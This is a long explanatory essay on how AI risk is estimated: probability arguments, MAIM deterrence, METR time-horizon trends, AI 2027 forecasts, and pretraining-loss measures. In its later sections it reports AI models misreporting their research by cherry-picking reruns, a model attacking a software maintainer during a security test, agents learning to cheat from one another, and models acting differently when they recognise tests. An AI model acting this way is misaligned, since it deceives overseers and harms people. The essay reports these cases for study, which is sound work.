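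The choice of steps can also affect the answer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. In principle, splitting a step should not change the total, but a cautious person who gives each step about 80 percent gets 26 percent from six steps and 11 percent from ten.

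The product is also the probability of only one route to disaster. Carlsmith wrote that there are many other ways to worry about AI, and his figure excludes them.

### Whether policy can use such a number

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They wrote that forecasters of AI extinction have to rely on judgment because they have no relevant record, like the past crashes insurers use to estimate the risk of a car crash, and no theory, like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. They also doubted that anyone could show skill at such forecasts. In one large forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among people with strong records of predicting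 other events.

Events may never settle which group judged better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and another gives 0.5 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the first will have given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 99.5 percent, so the result will only slightly favor the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected on political grounds. They argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's private judgment does not provide. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

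Defenders usually reply that every decision depends on some estimate. A government that does nothing about AI has in effect judged the risk too small to act on, and stating the number at least lets others dispute it. Ellsberg defended his guesses about nuclear war in much the same way in 1960. This is a good reason to write the estimates down, but doing so doesn't make them more accurate.

How accurate a probability estimate needs to be depends on the policy. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and two policies would each cut its probability by a tenth. One policy costs $1 billion and is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01 percent, so an official can approve it without deciding whether the chance is 0.38 percent or 5 percent. The other costs $1 trillion and is worth adopting only if the chance is above 10 percent, so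 Carlsmith's 2021 estimate would count against it and his revised estimate would support it. Valuing the catastrophe at ten times as much would lower both thresholds tenfold.

The Pentagon's 1964 study of missile defense avoided a similar problem by comparing each side's costs instead of estimating the chance of war. For AI, an official can look for safety measures cheap enough to be justified at any plausible level of risk. But the case for the most expensive proposals, such as stopping the development of advanced AI for years, depends on how large the risk is, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

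### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The other danger is a war over who builds the most powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a country with sole control of such a system could dominate its rivals, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and if every country foresaw this, none would try to race ahead alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

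Sabotage would start small and escalate if the rival did not stop. A country might secretly degrade the training of a new model, then openly attack the project's computers over the internet, and then bomb its datacenters. As a last resort, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks are feasible because leading AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware in hot, conspicuous buildings that would be hard to put underground.

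The clearest trigger they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A rival would have to distinguish this from ordinary research in which AI assists people. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and datacenters, but progress also depends on new algorithms and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a government might mistake their surveillance for theft.

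An invented example shows how much depends on observation. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 percent chance that a country's rival has begun a recursion. The country's intelligence service would detect a real recursion 90 percent of the time, but it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of months without one. An alarm then has only a 15 percent chance of being real. Over two years without a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71 percent.

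Whether a country should attack when an alarm has a 15 percent chance of being real depends on the payoffs. If sabotage always works and the country loses 20 by using it, but would lose 100 if dominated, it should attack only when the chance is above 20 percent, so it should wait. If it would lose 1,000 if dominated, the threshold falls to 2 percent and it should attack at every alarm, even though about 85 percent of alarms are false. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the stakes as national survival, which suggests the larger loss.

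This is close to Schelling's model of surprise attack, which also depended on guessed payoffs. Arnold describes the same spiral, in which each side may attack because it expects to be attacked if it seems close to success. But sabotage might be much less dangerous for the attacker than a nuclear first strike, which makes it more tempting. These governments would also be reacting to research that might have a peaceful purpose, whereas Schelling's feared an attack.

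Better information would make alarms much more reliable. If inspections cut false alarms from 5 percent of months to 0.5 percent, an alarm would be right about 65 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and other ways to verify what a rival is doing. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that countries are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they can't tell when the threat should apply.

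### The dispute over sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find none clearly present for AI. Four seem to be missing: a clear trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. The other three, including whether sabotage would succeed, are uncertain. Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a rival could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

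Hendrycks and Khoja replied that some of these conditions don't apply. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, but a country practicing MAIM would act first, so it wouldn't need to survive an attack or identify an attacker. They also argued that triggers can be vague, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. In their view, the race itself creates the danger of war, and agreed steps of escalation would reduce that danger.

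This is a weaker answer to the objection that the target might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war by attacking a datacenter.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two sets of war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them but didn't stop them. A six-month delay could still matter to a country three months behind, unless its rival imposed the same delay in return. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or putting large numbers of them in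 datacenters, which outsiders can see more easily. Drawing it there would also delay some of AI's benefits.

The case for MAIM also depends on how fast AI would improve. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to stop it. If it took days, rivals might notice too late. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a long series of uneven advances, in which case no single moment would justify an attack. So the threat works best at intermediate speeds. Garwin made a similar criticism of Safeguard, which he thought would help only against a narrow range of Soviet forces.

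Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also thinks that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Schelling wanted each side's weapons to be hard to destroy, but Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation.

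RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory to the AI race. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow faster by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, can make cooperation possible.

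The starting result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is better whatever the rival does. But if sabotage also reduces the payoff of any country that uses it by 2, perhaps through sanctions or retaliation, cooperation is better whatever the rival does. Any reduction greater than 1 reverses the result, so a policymaker would need a good estimate of its size before relying on the model's prediction.

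### Riding out an attack

Two other RAND analysts, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose protection as an alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defenses against an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

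Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. RAND's analysts gave the Air Force similar advice about its bombers in the 1950s. Mazarr also recommends resilience, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

The Rideout strategy relies less on intelligence services than MAIM does, because a country can protect its datacenters without knowing how close its rival is to superintelligence. But it assumes that a country that falls behind can still defend itself. If the first superintelligence could disable every rival's weapons, surviving earlier attacks would not help much. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is also not meant to slow AI development, so other policies would have to address the danger that a country loses control of its own system.

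The Air Force's bombers had to survive for only a few hours before taking off, while an AI industry would have to keep working through months of sabotage. The industry also depends on power stations, chip factories and a few experts, and an attacker could target whichever is weakest. Kent's question about missile defense therefore applies here too: how much would the United States have to spend on protection for every extra dollar its rival spends on sabotage?

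## AI risk estimates built on measurements

Other researchers start from tests of existing AI systems. They time people on software tasks, count how often models complete the same tasks, and record what models do when they have a chance to cheat or cause damage. Unlike analysts of nuclear war, they get new data every few months. But each test covers only one system on particular tasks, so researchers still need further assumptions to estimate what later systems will do in the world.

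### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best known of these measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so it measures the task's difficulty rather than how long the model works. Models usually complete tasks several times faster than people do.

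METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays experts in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
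3. It fits a curve that falls from near 100 percent success on the shortest tasks to near zero on the longest, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

Suppose a model's odds of completing a task are *h*/*t*, where *t* is the time a human takes and *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon. If *h* is one hour, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. In practice, METR fits the steepness of the curve relating success to task length separately for each model.

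The gap grows at higher levels of reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent whose chance of failing is the same for every minute a task would take a human. The agent's 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth of its 50 percent horizon. If it completed 40-hour tasks half the time, it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

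A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR times people who have never seen the project before, so they resemble new contractors more than employees who know the code. Unlike most jobs, the tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

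### Extrapolating the trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real software work, then within five years AI would automate many tasks that take people a month.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months if each takes seven months and 30 months if each takes four. The choice of doubling time therefore moves the date by almost two years.

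An error in the horizon matters less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

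This makes the trend a fairly robust description of the past, but an analyst still has to choose which period to project forward. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, made up a sizable share of spending on computing.

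That slowdown had not appeared by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a work week and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 167 hours in about seven months.

The latest values are also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set had few tasks that the newest models could not do. By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In November METR added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model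 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. It found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost as hard as each other for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI will seem to improve very quickly while it is moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. This effect cannot explain the rapid growth in time horizons in 2026, because the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

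Forecasters can discover their mistakes quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, and the horizon reported in November, a work week, is at the top of her range. Convoy analysts had the same advantage, because they could keep checking their advice against new crossings.

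### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. One of the forecasts behind the scenario extended METR's trend, giving substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

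The table shows what the first assumption does. It gives the number of months a model needs to reach a horizon of 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Seven months per doubling | Four months per doubling | Four months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93 | 53 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 52 | 30 | 22 |

In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24), so even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Making the starting horizon 60 times shorter delays the arrival of a month-long horizon by only about eight months, compared with about 24 if every doubling took four months.

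In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a long critique that emphasized this property. If a forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today, titotal argued, its answer comes from the shape of the curve, and the forecasters had given little reason for choosing that shape. The curve also fitted the historical data poorly, and a graph the forecasters had shown the public did not come from their model.

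Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the acceleration. He argued that if AI eventually matches people on tasks of any length, its horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling can never produce an infinite horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one-week to two-week tasks.

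The reply gives a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last. A forecaster could accept Lifland's argument and still assume steady doublings until the horizon reaches a year of work. The group came close to conceding this in August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses." Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, and experts disagree strongly about whether growth should accelerate.

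The group has revised its dates in both directions:

- Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using such a system.
- In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list new data and a shorter doubling time among the reasons.
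- In August the dates moved slightly earlier, and the group added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.
- In November all of the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher," a more advanced milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

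The April change came partly from data and partly from judgment. Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent reliability horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the rate he was using. The revision may have been reasonable, but the model's score did not determine it.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. According to METR's *Notes*, in February Thomas Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the group's model, which predicted 99 percent automation of AI research in around 2032.

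The November revision followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that these estimates put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised that figure to 75 percent.

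Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the doubled pace. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The Senate faced a similar problem in 1969, when a key number in the dispute over missile silos was classified.

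In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024, too early for AI programmers to be the cause. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in late 2025. The speedups may instead have come when each company learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, each company gets the speedup only once, and it does not cause further speedups.

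### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that does not require timing people or a list of tasks. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing between two such options.

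Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's internal code. They fitted two straight lines, in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

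This shape is consistent with self-accelerating progress, but a single delay could also produce it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. An OpenAI executive had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fitted lines imply that the loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year over the whole period, so steady research that OpenAI could not use until 2026 would account for the same total. If AI is accelerating the research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster, whereas the effect of clearing a backlog should fade.

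Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Time horizons grew enormously in between, so most of the improvement must have come from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports worries that the test text was small and that a change in how models split text into pieces could have distorted the curve, but he doubts that its shape is an artifact.

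### Asking AI to invent a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested more directly whether AI could do AI research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for the later stages of training and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

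On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved 15 percent. Even that improvement seemed to come from methods it had already learned. Fable's method did not help.

Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Fable wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

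Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out the idea even when they knew it.

The test used only one human invention, which the researchers chose after it had succeeded. Most human projects fail too, and a typical team given the same computing time and no hint might also have fallen well short of SDPO. The test is therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably match a published advance, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an average researcher. It also doesn't contradict the estimate that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to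 replace them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects more broadly to using benchmarks for this purpose, because most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while much of research consists of deciding what to try and whether a result means anything. METR's November update included some open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

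### From benchmarks to ordinary work

Stricter checking can also lower a score substantially. METR asked software project maintainers to review code that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Code that passes its tests can still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or fit poorly with the rest of the project.

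In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that these models' successors led Epoch's index of benchmark results but still did not meet the employee standard.

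*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest gap. It compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap between them would mean that real work lagged the benchmarks by only about 18 months. Naam argues that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly, so the lag is getting longer. That would be a serious problem for forecasts based on METR's trend, but the argument rests on data from June to October 2026.

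The comparison also depends on what employees ask for. Naam considers the objection that some of their tasks may be impossible. If a quarter were, even a perfect model would succeed at most 75 percent of the time and would have no 80 percent horizon. Records of real requests can therefore understate what AI can do at work, although METR's clean tasks probably overstate it.

### Experiments on harm

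Even a perfect measure of AI ability would mainly help researchers judge the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that powerful AI agents become possible. Researchers need different experiments to learn whether AI would cause harm or help someone else cause it.

A randomized trial can show whether AI helps people do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site recruited 153 novices for a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core series (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

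The result contrasts with AI's high scores on written biology tests, and it suggests that knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate from 6 to 12 percent. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On the task with the largest difference, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6.

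So the trial is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't establish that they gave no help. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Such trials take months, so the models are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

Other researchers study what AI does by itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

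The institute could rerun the scenario with one detail changed, which can't be done with an accident. In October it reported that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. This counts against the most reassuring explanation, that the model attacked because it treated the target as part of the exercise, but doesn't rule it out, since the model may not have treated what it was told as true.

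When the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Thorstad had been somewhat reassured by GPT-4o's refusal to harm people in a hypothetical case. The replay shows that a model can answer such a question correctly and still act against its answer during a task.

In 17 experiments published in November 2026, Sumer Vaid tested whether AI agents learn from one another to cheat, meaning to get credit for a task without doing it properly. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

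In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Suppose a company tests agents one at a time, finds that 2 percent cheat, and then uses them in a network where half have a cheating neighbor. About 23 percent of the agents would cheat, more than ten times the rate the company measured, even though its test was accurate for agents working alone.

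These experiments show what can happen under chosen conditions but don't measure how often those conditions occur in practice. They are still much more informative than counting possible goals, because a researcher can change one condition and see how the behavior changes.

### Tests that models recognize

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. METR's Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

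Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 8.2 percent of all tests. If a later version recognizes 90 percent, the rate falls to 1.9 percent, although its behavior in real situations is the same.

The British replay may be an example. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both. To help tell which, researchers can make the scenarios more realistic, or compare runs where a model mentions being tested with runs where it does not. That comparison is imperfect because a model can suspect a test without saying so.

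### Measures that become targets

A measure can also become less useful when people have a reason to improve the number. The body count in Vietnam became a poor guide to the war partly because officers' careers depended on the count. AI developers compete on benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues liken models trained for a particular benchmark to students taught specifically for the SAT. METR keeps some tasks private, which makes them harder to train for.

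Pretraining loss has been fairly safe from this problem because companies used it mainly for their own research. That would change under a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the loss figures. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

A company could evade a limit on pre-training perplexity by making its model worse at predicting text without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary English badly whenever a Z came up, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. They still think the proposal would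 do some good as one of several limits.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Under a limit on loss alone, a company could stop improving pretraining and put its money into reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting more capable while the measured loss stayed the same.
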